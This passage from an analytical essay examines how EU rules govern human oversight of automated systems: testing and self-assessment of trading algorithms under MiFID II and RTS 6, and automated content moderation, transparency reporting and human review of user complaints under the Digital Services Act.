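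Firms also need to decide what counts as one strategy. If a firm treats its trading in 50 markets as a single strategy, a test in one market may appear to cover the other 49. If it claims thousands of strategies, nobody can examine each one properly. ESMA now defines a strategy by its trading objective and by behaviour that an observer can distinguish, which should make both extremes harder to defend.

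### When a trader approves every order

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention". Suppose software proposes to buy 5,000 shares at €20.10 immediately. The firm might argue that this is human trading because the order can't leave the firm until a trader clicks "approve".

ESMA rejects this argument because the software still set the order's terms. It treats the trader's approval as a way of controlling the risks of algorithmic trading, and the firm's other duties still apply. The exemption for order processing covers only systems that determine none of an order's parameters, such as a router that only picks the venue. A "smart" router that also changes the order's size or price falls under the rules.

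This interpretation isn't binding, and it doesn't quite fit the words "limited or no", since a trader who carefully considers every order intervenes a good deal. But the opposite interpretation would let a firm escape its duties on testing, throttles and kill switches by adding a button for a trader to press. The confirmation boxes at Citigroup suggest that such a button would be a poor substitute for those controls.

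Software that makes only the investment decision, such as recommending a share, is exempt from the tests described above if a person then executes the order by hand. That person at least has to enter the order and choose how to trade it, which gives them more opportunity to notice a mistake than a click would.

### The yearly stress test and self-assessment

Every year a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the peak number of messages and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months. The stress test must also cover the firm's controls, including its pre-trade limits, live monitoring and kill functionality. This could expose a weakness like that of Knight's monitoring screen, which fell behind when volume was high. Culley suspected that the firms in his interviews had never tried their kill switches, and such a firm would struggle to show that its switch works under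 stress.

Testing at double the peak of the past six months is a simple standard, but its difficulty depends on how busy those months were. A quiet half-year makes the test easier, even though it doesn't make the next crash any milder. The test also measures only an algorithm's capacity, not how it trades. An algorithm might process 8 million messages without delay and still sell into a collapsing market, so firms also need to simulate difficult market conditions.

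The stress test is part of an annual self-assessment, in which the firm reviews its algorithms, its approval process, its plans for disruption and its overall compliance. The risk management staff write a validation report with help from people who understand the technology. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must fix the deficiencies identified in it. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article and state in the self-assessment whether it complies with each.

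This process is more demanding than the chief executive's certificate under the US Market Access Rule, because people with different jobs must write, audit and approve the report. But they all work for the firm and may miss the same problems. Even an accurate assessment doesn't guarantee action. Citigroup's London desk still had no basket limit a year after the firm listed its own weaknesses.

### Knowledge or paperwork

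RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the details. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge traders. These duties match knowledge and power, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Regulators' reviews give some idea of how far firms meet them.

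The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic assessment of Algorithmic Trading Firms’ compliance with RTS 6* (2021) found that firms in Ireland had good controls but kept poor records. Staff were experienced and testing was strong, but firms couldn't describe their test environments in enough detail. Most self-assessments dealt poorly with governance, testing methods and the role of internal audit. Boards took little part in setting or challenging the main controls, and some firms had no formal plan for what compliance staff should do after somebody activated the kill switch. A&L Goodbody's *Financial Services Regulation and Compliance* (2023) reports that the regulator later carried out a separate review of the self-assessments.

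For its 2025 review of ten British firms, the FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, then asked for more data and met with the firms. The self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, but the quality of the underlying work varied widely.

| Subject | Practice at stronger firms | Practice at weaker firms |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Had outside auditors review it and tracked the resulting improvements | Left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing or compliance training |
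| Compliance staff | Questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market | Lacked the technical knowledge to challenge trading effectively |
| Changes | Checked whether staff had wrongly classed a material change as minor | Had no clear written definition of a material change |
| Simulation | Added new episodes of market stress as they occurred | Used unsophisticated tests or too few scenarios |
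| Launch | Sent small pilot trades and examined them closely | Left it unclear who was responsible for important steps |

The stronger firms seem to have used the process to learn about their algorithms. A compliance officer who asks a developer what an algorithm will do when prices fall might get the design changed before launch. Compliance staff who can't follow the developer's answer may only sign off on the algorithm.

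The FCA reports its findings in terms of "some" or "most" firms, so readers can't tell how many fell short on each point. It asked two firms for attestations, which are formal confirmations meant to ensure they fixed their problems (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). By September 2025, only a month after publishing the review, it had sent firms no further data requests.

The EU's supervisory action of 2024 covered more countries but produced less public detail. ESMA (2024) announced that it would examine how firms set their pre-trade controls and risk limits, who monitored them, and what happened when firms outsourced trading outside the EU. It had already sent questionnaires to a sample of firms after the 2022 crash. Neither this announcement nor the closing statement, which Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reproduces,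 gives the number of firms, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the finding that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The lack of robustness is more worrying than the divergence, which isn't necessarily bad because a market maker and a pension fund's broker need different limits.

Regulators who start from documents will also notice missing documents more easily than a firm's lack of understanding. In both Ireland and the UK, some firms tested their algorithms but didn't properly document how. Knight, by contrast, had a written assessment that described its controls but missed the dangerous gap between them, so a regulator that relied only on paperwork could have judged it safer than those firms.

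The FCA found that many firms kept detailed lists of their algorithms, showing what each was supposed to do, who owned it and who could operate it. Such a list is still useful in an emergency, because somebody who sees strange orders can use it to find the right person to call. At some firms, though, the list didn't name the approved operators.

### Models that keep changing

Machine learning makes it harder to know whether a past test still applies. A firm may regularly recalibrate a model to fit recent data and consider no single change important enough to test. ESMA warns that these small changes can add up to a material one.

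Suppose a model normally sends orders for 1,000 shares and each weekly recalibration makes them 1% larger. After a year, its orders would be for about 1,680 shares (1,000 × 1.01⁵²), but someone comparing each week's model with the previous week's would see only a 1% change. If the firm instead compared each new version with the last one it had tested, and retested when order size had changed by 10%, it would retest after ten weeks.

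Changes to a trading algorithm are hard to measure because a recalibrated model might trade as before on ordinary days but behave differently in a crash. A firm would therefore have to rerun its stress scenarios as well as compare average orders. ESMA lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting, but leaves the firm to decide how large a change requires it.

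ESMA reasons that compliance staff can't have the required general understanding unless the firm's algorithms are explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It isn't clear how much the firm must explain. A compliance officer may know that a model predicts prices from recent orders without knowing why it sold a particular share at 10:03. The officer might then know enough to ask sensible questions about the model's risks, but not enough to judge whether the sale was a mistake.

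In some firms, the AI only produces a signal, such as a forecast that a share will fall, and a conventional algorithm places orders based on it, often without human intervention. That algorithm may have passed every test and still trade badly on a bad forecast. ESMA therefore wants firms to consider the full range of signals a model could produce when they set their pre-trade limits.

### Software from outside suppliers

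A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6. It may use the supplier's test environment, but it remains responsible for the testing. ESMA expects the firm's contract with the supplier to give the firm access to test records and performance data, and expects the firm to take an active part in setting the limits.

The supplier of a trading algorithm often knows much more about it than the firm using it. Firms in the FCA's review that used outside algorithms relied on their suppliers' simulations, and some didn't understand well how those algorithms had been developed. ESMA accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a supplier's system, and lets the firm meet some technical requirements through a contract that commits the supplier to comply. The regulator can then hold the firm responsible, but the people who could find the fault work for the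 supplier.

The firm's position resembles that of a "liability sponge", the term Crootof and colleagues use for an employee who takes the blame for a machine. The firm has more choice than the employee because it can refuse to buy software it can't inspect. Refusing gives it less leverage if it is small or every supplier offers similar terms.

### Whether trading needs its own AI rules

The EU AI Act doesn't currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, so its strictest duties don't apply to them. In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti argues that trading should count as high-risk and proposes extending the Act's approach to it. Under his proposal, regulators would rank AI systems by the methods they use, what they can do and how much depends on them. He finds the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight more detailed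 than those in Article 17(2) of MiFID II.

The comparison is informative, but it needs to include RTS 6, which contains most of the EU's detailed duties on testing and staffing. Azzutti also compares duties on different parties, since the AI Act requirements he lists apply to providers of AI systems, while MiFID II regulates the financial firms that use them. This difference helps his case where suppliers are concerned, because they hold much of the knowledge that firms lack.

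His concern about market manipulation is also hard to address with existing tests, because a model trained to make money might discover a manipulative strategy that nobody intended. The FCA found that some firms focused during testing on whether an algorithm worked, and considered misconduct more thoroughly only after trades had taken place. If a model can learn misconduct for itself, this delay could allow manipulative trades before anyone has checked for them thoroughly.

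Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues, in *Why Europe Needs a ‘MiFID III’ for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, want binding AI rules too, but would put them in a revised financial directive. They consider the AI Act's high-risk list too blunt for investment services. They object that MiFID II has no binding rules on model design, data governance, explainability or traceability, that ESMA's guidance isn't enforceable, and that software developers fall outside the directive.

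Much of their argument concerns investment advice, where a model might recommend unsuitable products to private investors. The gap is narrower for algorithmic trading because RTS 6, which is binding, requires firms to trace each order to an algorithm and record who approved each material change. But RTS 6 doesn't require firms to trace a decision back to the model's training data, and the warning about accumulating changes appears only in ESMA's non-binding guidance.

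The argument for technology-neutral rules is that orders cause the harm, whatever software produced them. A price collar blocks an order priced too far from the market whether it came from a neural network or a simple formula, and the accidents at Knight and Citigroup happened without AI. Ghetti and colleagues accept that neutral rules can, in principle, adapt to new technology. Special rules would depend on a definition of AI, which would give firms near the boundary a reason to describe their models as ordinary statistics. Azzutti acknowledges that regulators would have to define and rank AI applications without legal ambiguity, which would be difficult. Some firms already leave parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments, so new duties might only make the reports longer.

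These arguments are persuasive against a broad new regime, but the present rules may still be inadequate. Lawmakers could turn ESMA's warning about small changes into a duty to compare every algorithm with its last tested version. They could also require suppliers to share test results with the firms they supply. Both duties would work for any software, so lawmakers wouldn't need to define AI. But rules on training data make sense only for systems that learn from data, so lawmakers would have to say which systems those are.

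## What the Digital Services Act asks of the first moderation decision

RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise a trading algorithm before it goes live. Articles 14 to 17 of the DSA do not require this for software that removes posts, and they let the software make the first decision on a post without a human. The DSA's definition of content moderation covers activities "whether automated or not", and *Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec, 2024) reads it as including almost anything a platform does about its users' content. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) compares the DSA with other EU rules on online content and concludes that the DSA requires human review only if a user learns of a decision and contests it.

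Platforms use this freedom often. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's software acted without prior human review on 93.8% of the content that broke its rules, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

The DSA instead imposes duties on how platforms make the first decision, the broadest of which is in Article 14(4). It requires a platform to enforce its rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with regard for users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. In principle, this could limit automation. A platform would struggle to defend as proportionate a classifier that deleted every comment containing a certain slur, including comments by people describing abuse they had received. But the article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or specify which cases need a person. The platform judges both first, and it can reasonably argue that only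 software can deal with millions of posts a day.

### One removed comment

Suppose a woman in Denmark quotes an insult she received in order to criticise it, and a classifier removes her comment as hate speech. Under Article 17 the platform owes her a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect, whether or not she asks for one. It must tell her:

- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long;
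- the facts it relied on, including whether somebody had reported the comment;
- whether software detected the comment, and what part software played in the decision;
- which law or platform rule the comment broke, and why;
- how she can challenge the decision, for example through an internal complaint.

Enarsson quotes a statement that TikTok filed after removing a post as hate speech. It describes the company's policy on hateful behaviour in general terms, mentions that TikTok enforces its rules through "a mix of technology and human moderation", and ends with "We have used automated measures in making this decision." If the Danish user received this text, she would know that software was involved, but not which words had caused the removal or that the software had missed the quotation marks. She might even think that a moderator had read her comment, because the text mentions human moderation.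 Only the accompanying form shows that the decision was fully automated.

Article 17 requires platforms to explain their decisions only for a fixed list of restrictions, from showing a post to fewer people to suspending an account. Platforms don't have to explain restrictions on deceptive bulk advertising.

If another user had reported the comment as illegal, the platform would have to answer that person too. Article 16(6) requires platforms to handle such notices in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. If the platform uses automated means to process or decide on the notice, it must say so in its answer.

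This duty covers only notices of illegal content, not reports that a post breaks the platform's own rules. Platforms offer both routes, but make it much easier to report a breach of their rules. Reporting a threat on Facebook took five clicks as a breach of the rules and at least 15 as a breach of the law, according to HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025). Many people who mean to report something illegal therefore probably give up, without knowing it, their right to be told about automation.

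### Answers after exactly 30 minutes

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people targeted by online abuse, tested how platforms handle these notices. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 pieces of content on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, after lawyers had checked that each was very likely illegal.

TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to process 62% of the reports it handled in 2024. The share fell to 36% in 2025, but many other decisions took a multiple of 30 minutes, such as 1 day, 7 hours and 30 minutes. None of TikTok's answers mentioned automation. X decided 30% of reports in under ten minutes, although it states that people review all of them. HateAid takes these times as a sign that both platforms make many automated decisions without labelling them.

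The response times alone can't prove this. Moderators don't finish their work at exact half-hour intervals, so software almost certainly controls when TikTok sends its answers, but it could be holding a moderator's decision until a timer runs out. On X, a person with no backlog could read and judge a short insult within a few minutes. HateAid also acknowledges that its sample isn't representative, and it had no access to the platforms' internal records.

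TikTok's own transparency report, which HateAid cites, is stronger evidence. In it, the company explains that software first checks a notice against TikTok's rules, and a moderator considers the law only if the software finds no violation. Since Article 16(6) covers the processing of a notice as well as the decision, TikTok should apparently have disclosed automation even when a moderator made the final decision.

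Proper labelling might not help users much, though. If software checks every notice first, every answer will carry the same label, and whoever sent the notice still won't know whether a person read it.

### The public database

Under Article 24(5), platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. *Automated Transparency* (2024) contrasts this database with periodic reports, because platforms update it continuously and researchers can analyse the raw entries. For each decision, the platform states whether software detected the content and whether the decision was "not", "partially" or "fully" automated.

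Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million entries that eight large social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023. They compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports. The reports covered periods that overlapped only partly with those 100 days, or not at all, so small differences mean little, but some differences were large.

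| Platform | Automation in its own report | Automation in the database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Software removed 45% of the removed content, leaving out advertisements | 95% |
| Facebook | Software removed 94% of the removed content | No decision "fully" automated, nearly all "partially" |
| X | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts | None |

Pinterest's figures were broadly consistent, so it was possible to fill in the database properly.

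Facebook's mismatch comes from what counts as human involvement. Its owner, Meta, reported that software usually removes a post by itself when its confidence score is high enough, and that human reviewers assess the software's accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially automated" because of those reviewers, but they disagree with the label, since no person takes part in the removal itself. Their reading is more useful to the person whose post was removed, because a reviewer who checks the software's accuracy has some authority over the system but never had a chance to save that post. Since the same label covers both situations, users of the database can't tell whether a moderator decided a case or only audited a sample.

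X's entries are harder to explain as a difference of interpretation. X marked all 466,400 of its decisions as manual and dated each one to the day the content was posted. Nearly all the decisions concerned "synthetic media", such as AI-generated images, but in its own report X mostly described action against spam accounts and violent or abusive posts.

*When Transparency Falls Short*, a later audit by Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), covered 1.58 billion entries from the same eight platforms between March and October 2024. X still marked 99% of its recent decisions as manual and still reported no delay. Average use of one vague category, "scope of platform service", fell only from 43% in the first 100 days to 41% in the latest 100. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields. On one day in May, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries that recorded moderation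 before the content was published. These were only about 0.1% of its entries that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them.

The audit covered the European Parliament elections of June 2024, for which platforms claimed to have taken special measures such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. Tessa and colleagues found almost no trace of these measures in the entries. The exception was LinkedIn, which on 11 September removed a large number of comments, by then about 45 days old, as election misinformation, almost all by human decision. The researchers accept that the other platforms' teams may have done useful work that didn't lead to removals, but outsiders can't confirm this from the database.

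### What a published error rate can show

Article 15 requires platforms to report indicators of their software's accuracy and its possible rate of error, and to describe any safeguards. Article 42 requires very large platforms to also break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Since July 2025, common templates have made the reports easier to compare, and platforms published the first harmonised set in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents the reports as a way for regulators and civil society to hold platforms accountable.

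The platform decides which removals were wrong when it calculates its error rate. It can do this by counting the removals it reverses after complaints. Suppose software removes 1 million comments and 50,000 of the removals are mistakes, a true error rate of 5%. If users complain about only one in 50 of those mistakes and win every time, the platform reverses 1,000 decisions and can report an error rate of 0.1%.

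The platform could instead have moderators recheck a random sample. This does not rely on user complaints, but a moderator who sees the software's decision first may agree with it. The result also depends on how the moderator interprets the rules. If the platform's policy is too broad, software that applies it correctly will look accurate.

An average can also hide the cases where human judgment matters most. If 980,000 of the removed comments were spam, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 20,000 were political jokes, with an error rate of 30%, the overall error rate would be only about 0.7%. A breakdown by language would show whether the software performs poorly in Danish, but not whether it fails to recognize irony in every language.

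Even a perfect error rate would measure the software rather than human control over it. Two platforms could both report 2% even if moderators at one study the mistakes each week and adjust the classifier, while nobody at the other looks at them. To tell the platforms apart, an outsider would need to know how often moderators depart from the software's proposal, how long they spend on a case, and what changes after they find a pattern of errors. Articles 15 and 42 don't specifically require any of this information. The published rates are still worth keeping because someone could use them to spot a bad system, or one that is getting worse.

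### Fewer moderators

Article 42 also requires very large platforms to report the number, qualifications and languages of the people who moderate content for the EU. These figures are easier to interpret than error rates, because a platform with no Danish-speaking moderators has no moderator who can read a Danish comment in the original.

Three of the eight platforms in the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* were in that position in the second half of 2025: LinkedIn, X and Pinterest. TikTok had 11 Danish-speaking moderators, YouTube 24 and Snapchat 56. Facebook and Instagram shared 25, the same number as in 2023. Moderation can change even when the headcount doesn't. The ministry cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its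 policies.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, as Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) calculates from the company's reports. That is a drop of 41%, though the number rose by 64 in the latest half-year.

In August 2025 TikTok planned to cut several hundred jobs in the UK, along with others in Asia. It said it wanted to concentrate the work in fewer places and expose moderators to less graphic material, according to Mezha's *TikTok звільняє сотні модераторів через впровадження ШІ*. The cuts coincided with preparations for a union vote at the London office. In July 2026 TikTok announced about 300 job losses in Ireland as part of a reorganisation that relies more on AI. *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026) reports that the company also promised hundreds of new specialised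 posts in Dublin.

TikTok assigns moderation by language rather than by region, so job losses in one country can affect users in others. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK Parliament's science and technology committee, warned that the London cuts could put users at real risk, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. Moderators told The Independent that the software mistakes hand gestures for guns and marks on walls for blood, and misses abuse written in emojis. They have an interest in keeping human moderators, but HateAid's tests support their claim about emojis. In 2024 TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of the reports about clearly illegal content written in emojis or other coded language.

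Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on its own AI. According to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*, Meta argued that the new systems understand far more languages and would be better at catching scams and fake celebrity accounts. People would design, train and evaluate the systems, and would still decide critical cases such as appeals against disabled accounts. Trading has a similar division of labour, with people setting the limits and software handling the individual orders.

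Meta employees told The Guardian about "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds, and software that removes legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). A company spokesperson replied that in tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. If moderators get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would leave 8.7, and those could still be concentrated in smaller languages. Meta's figure also compares how well software and people decide individual cases, while the company's plan depends on people being able to correct the software. In HuffPost Greece's *Meta*, one employee described trying several times to raise a problem with a moderation team and finding that the whole team no longer existed. Someone who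 notices that a classifier keeps removing quoted insults in Danish can't do much without a colleague who has the authority to change it.

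## What the right to human review of a moderation complaint requires

The Danish woman whose comment a classifier removed can ask for another review by filing an internal complaint under Article 20 of the DSA. The platform could remove her comment without involving people, but it must involve them in handling her complaint. It is less clear whether a person has to read what she wrote or only supervise software that reads it.

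### Who can complain, and about what

The compliance firm Prighter reproduces the article in full on its page *Internal complaint-handling system*. The article gives the right to complain to users whose posts, accounts or income the platform has restricted, and to people who reported illegal content and didn't get the result they wanted. If the platform had left the woman's comment up, the user who reported it could have complained instead. Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process* that both sides can complain at once if a platform removes only part of what somebody reported.

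The right is less certain for someone who reported the comment only as a breach of the platform's own rules. Article 20 covers decisions "whether or not to remove" a post, which could include a refusal to act on such a report. But the period for complaining starts when the platform informs the user under Article 16 or 17, and neither article requires an answer to such a report. This could affect many people, because platforms make it easier to report a breach of their rules than a breach of the law.

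Article 20 of the DSA lets users contest four kinds of decision: removing a post or making it less visible, suspending or ending a service, suspending or closing an account, and limiting what a user can earn. According to Husovec, users can't use it to contest a warning label. He also thinks that they generally can't use it against a removal that a public authority ordered under Article 9, and must challenge the order itself. Small companies are exempt from all of Article 20.

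The woman can complain for at least six months from the day the platform tells her about the removal. Husovec infers that the platform may hide her comment at once but can't permanently delete it until that period ends, because it might have to restore it.

### What the platform must do with a complaint

Filing a complaint must be free, electronic and easy. The platform must then handle it in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". The European Parliament had wanted a deadline of ten working days, but the final text has no fixed deadline.

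The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. For a removed post, the complaint must show both that the post is legal and that it doesn't break the platform's rules. If the platform bans a slur even in quotations, a user who quoted it won't get her comment back by proving that the comment is legal. Someone who reported content as illegal has to show that the platform's refusal to act was unfounded. A user with a suspended account can also argue that their conduct didn't justify the suspension.

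Finally, the platform must send her a reasoned decision and tell her where she can go next, including to an independent dispute body. The DSA doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be. Husovec expects, at a minimum, a proper response to the objections the user raised. If the woman explains that she quoted an insult to criticise it, the platform should therefore address the quotation and not just repeat its policy on hate speech.

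### Paragraph 6, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 6 requires platforms to take these decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means.

The DSA doesn't define "supervision", which in ordinary use can be close or distant. A driving instructor supervises a learner by watching every turn, ready to brake, while a factory manager supervises production without inspecting every item.

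"Appropriately qualified" is just as open to interpretation. A moderator deciding whether the woman's comment was hate speech would need to read Danish and know the platform's policy. Someone supervising the software would also need to understand its errors. "Staff" might mean only the platform's own employees or also workers at the outside companies that do much of the industry's moderation.

The words "not solely" exclude a fully automated decision but set no minimum for the human contribution. A decision could meet this requirement whether a person considered the complaint or only clicked a button.

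### How supervision entered the text

The Commission's 2020 proposal required only that decisions on complaints be "not solely taken on the basis of automated means". Member state governments kept those words in their position (Council of the EU, 2021). A negotiating table from January 2022 shows the three institutions' versions side by side (Council of the EU, 2022).

| Version | What it required |
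|---|---|
| Commission proposal | Decisions not solely automated |
| Council position | The same, with a sentence in the preamble making complaint systems "subject to human review" |
| Parliament position | Decisions not solely automated and "taken by qualified staff", with a human contact for complainants where necessary |
| Final text | Decisions not solely automated and taken "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" |

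The column for the agreed text is still empty beside this paragraph in the January table. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the night of 22 April, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, provisional agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. These documents show how the wording changed, but they don't give the reasons for the change.

The final version is stricter than the Commission's, which a platform might have met by having an untrained clerk approve whatever the software proposed. It is looser than Parliament's because it does not require qualified staff to make the decisions themselves. It looks like a compromise, though the negotiators may not have agreed on what supervision would involve.

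### The case for a person in every complaint

The wording of paragraph 6 gives a good reason to think that a person must be involved in each complaint. It joins two requirements with "and": qualified staff must supervise decisions, and the decisions must not be solely automated. If supervising the software were enough to meet the second requirement, it would add nothing to the first, and lawyers usually avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. Paragraph 6 also applies to the reasoned decisions that users receive, rather than to the complaint system as a whole.

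Husovec leans mildly towards this reading. He contrasts complaints with first decisions, and writes that the reasoned decisions on complaints "must be overseen by humans". He also refers to "persons handling such internal appeals", which suggests people working on individual cases. But a person can oversee a decision without making it, and he doesn't discuss whether one person could oversee a thousand decisions at a time.

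The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression have urged platforms to make human review of moderation decisions possible. The Rapporteur worries that software misses context and differences in language and culture, and that it may discriminate against vulnerable groups. Software could misread the woman's quoted insult, for example.

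These positions don't bind platforms. A platform could also make human review possible without providing it automatically, by letting software answer first and offering human review to any user who is still unhappy. But if nobody reads the complaint even when the user asks, it is hard to see how the platform has made human review of that decision possible.

The COVID-19 pandemic also provided some evidence for using people. Platforms had fewer moderators at work and relied more on software. Mistaken removals and appeals both increased, according to the Commission's impact assessment for the DSA. That software is now old, so this evidence can't show how often current systems make mistakes.

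### The case for supervising the system

Griffin and Stallman, writing for Verfassungsblog, argue that Article 20 doesn't require a person to look at every complaint. They rely partly on the word "supervision" and partly on recital 58 in the DSA's preamble, which calls for complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". In that wording, the systems must be subject to review, not each complaint.

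The recital is weak support for such a broad conclusion. A preamble can help to interpret an article but can't override it, and the phrase "subject to human review" also describes a system in which a person reads every complaint.

The drafting history, which Griffin and Stallman don't discuss, gives them a better argument. The negotiators could have adopted Parliament's phrase "taken by qualified staff" but agreed on something weaker. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive supports the same argument. It makes "decisions" to remove or block uploaded content subject to human review, so EU lawmakers already had a model for requiring human review of individual decisions.

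Their practical argument is about scale, and they quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who says that even the decisions users appeal would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce". Suppose a platform receives 1 million complaints in half a year and a moderator spends two minutes on each. That would take about 33,000 hours, the work of roughly 40 full-time moderators. At 20 minutes each, the platform would need about 400. A company the size of TikTok, which has thousands of moderators for the EU, could afford either, but a smaller platform with a similar share of complaints might struggle.

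The number of complaints therefore doesn't rule out human review, at least on those figures. Griffin and Stallman's worry about rubber-stamping is more convincing, because a platform under pressure to cut costs will prefer a two-minute review to a 20-minute one.

They also doubt that platforms could produce a consistent body of reasoned decisions, because content varies so much and platforms constantly revise their rules. This may be true, but it is more an argument against the DSA than an interpretation of it, since Article 20 entitles every complainant to a reasoned decision.

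The sampled reviews they prefer would require reviewers to understand what triggered the software. If the software confuses news about terrorism with terrorist recruitment, for example, a reviewer should be able to identify the features that distinguish them. They think "appropriately qualified" should include this ability. In the Danish case, such a reviewer could train the classifier to recognise quoted insults, which would help later users who quote one as well as the woman who complained.

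Rights-based arguments also support this reading. Discrimination often becomes visible only across many cases. A moderator who sees one complaint at a time may never notice that complaints in Danish fail twice as often as those in English. Moderators have rights too, and the Council of Europe has said platforms must consider the mental health and working conditions of people who review disturbing material. Sending every complaint to a person exposes more moderators to such material.

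Griffin and Stallman's exception for users who lose a whole account seems sensible, but paragraph 6 sets the same standard for a closed account and a hidden comment. Husovec partly agrees that the DSA should vary its procedures with the severity of the restriction, which implies that they don't vary enough now.

The drafting history is a strong argument against requiring a person to take every decision, and the words "not solely" are an almost equally strong argument against letting most complaints be decided without reaching a person. An interpretation between the two would fit the text better: software may prepare the answer, but a qualified person must see it and be able to change it before the platform sends it. Reviewers could still approve answers in a hurry.

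The question was open in 2024. Griffin and Stallman published their argument that February, days after the DSA took full effect. Neither they nor Husovec cite a ruling on paragraph 6, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it in a way that binds courts in every member state. Husovec thought that future codes of conduct might specify what qualifications the staff need.

### A comparison with data protection law

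The Court has interpreted similar words in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a German credit agency calculated a person's credit score and sent it to a bank, which refused a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank's choice depended strongly on it, even if a person made the final choice.

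The same reasoning could apply to complaints. If moderators accept the software's suggestion almost every time without considering the case, a court might conclude that the decision was solely automated in substance.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, and it may not apply to a hidden comment because the effect on the author may not be significant enough. The case for applying it is much stronger when a platform closes an account that provides someone's income. The DSA also covers companies and minor restrictions, but it requires human involvement only after a complaint, whereas the GDPR can apply to the first decision.

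The GDPR allows solely automated decisions if EU law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The DSA can be read as such a law, with the right to complain as one of the safeguards. Interpreting Article 20 of the DSA too loosely is therefore risky, because the safeguard weakens as complaints receive less human attention. If a platform relied on its contract with the user instead, the GDPR would give the user a right to human intervention, which the platform could hardly satisfy by checking a sample of other people's complaints.

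### Three ways to organise the work

Platforms could combine people and software in many ways. Three simple designs show how much depends on the interpretation.

| Design | If a person must consider every complaint | If people must supervise the system |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator decides, with the software's suggestion on screen | Satisfied, if the moderator really considers the case | Satisfied, though errors will recur unless somebody also corrects the software |
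| Software decides, and a person checks a 1% sample | Not satisfied for the other 99% | Satisfied, if the checkers are qualified and can change the software |
| Software reverses decisions automatically, and people see only refusals | Not satisfied for the reversals | Doubtful, because nobody checks the reversals |

Having a moderator decide looks safest legally, but how independently the moderator can review a complaint depends on working conditions. A moderator who handles 300 complaints in seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. If the screen already shows "uphold removal, 97% confidence", the easiest response is to agree. Hiding the suggestion until the moderator has reached a view would make the review more independent, though probably slower.

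Checking a sample is closest to what Griffin and Stallman recommend, apart from their exception for closed accounts. Suppose software decides 100,000 complaints, gets 5% of them wrong, and a person checks 1,000 at random. The checker will find about 50 of the 5,000 mistakes. If 40 of those 50 involve quoted insults, the platform can correct the software. But the woman in Denmark benefits only if the platform also reopens similar complaints it has already refused, which paragraph 6 doesn't specifically require.

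A random sample can also miss problems in languages with few complaints. If 500 of the complaints are in Danish, about five will be in the sample. Even if the software gets one Danish complaint in ten wrong, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it got all five right. The platform would have to check a larger share of Danish complaints to find the problem.

Paragraph 6 has no exception for decisions in the complainant's favour. Letting software reverse decisions on its own can harm other users, even if people examine every case in which the complainant would lose. If the complainant is someone who reported a post, a reversal means that the software removes another user's post without anyone looking at it. Restoring a threatening post could harm the person it threatens.

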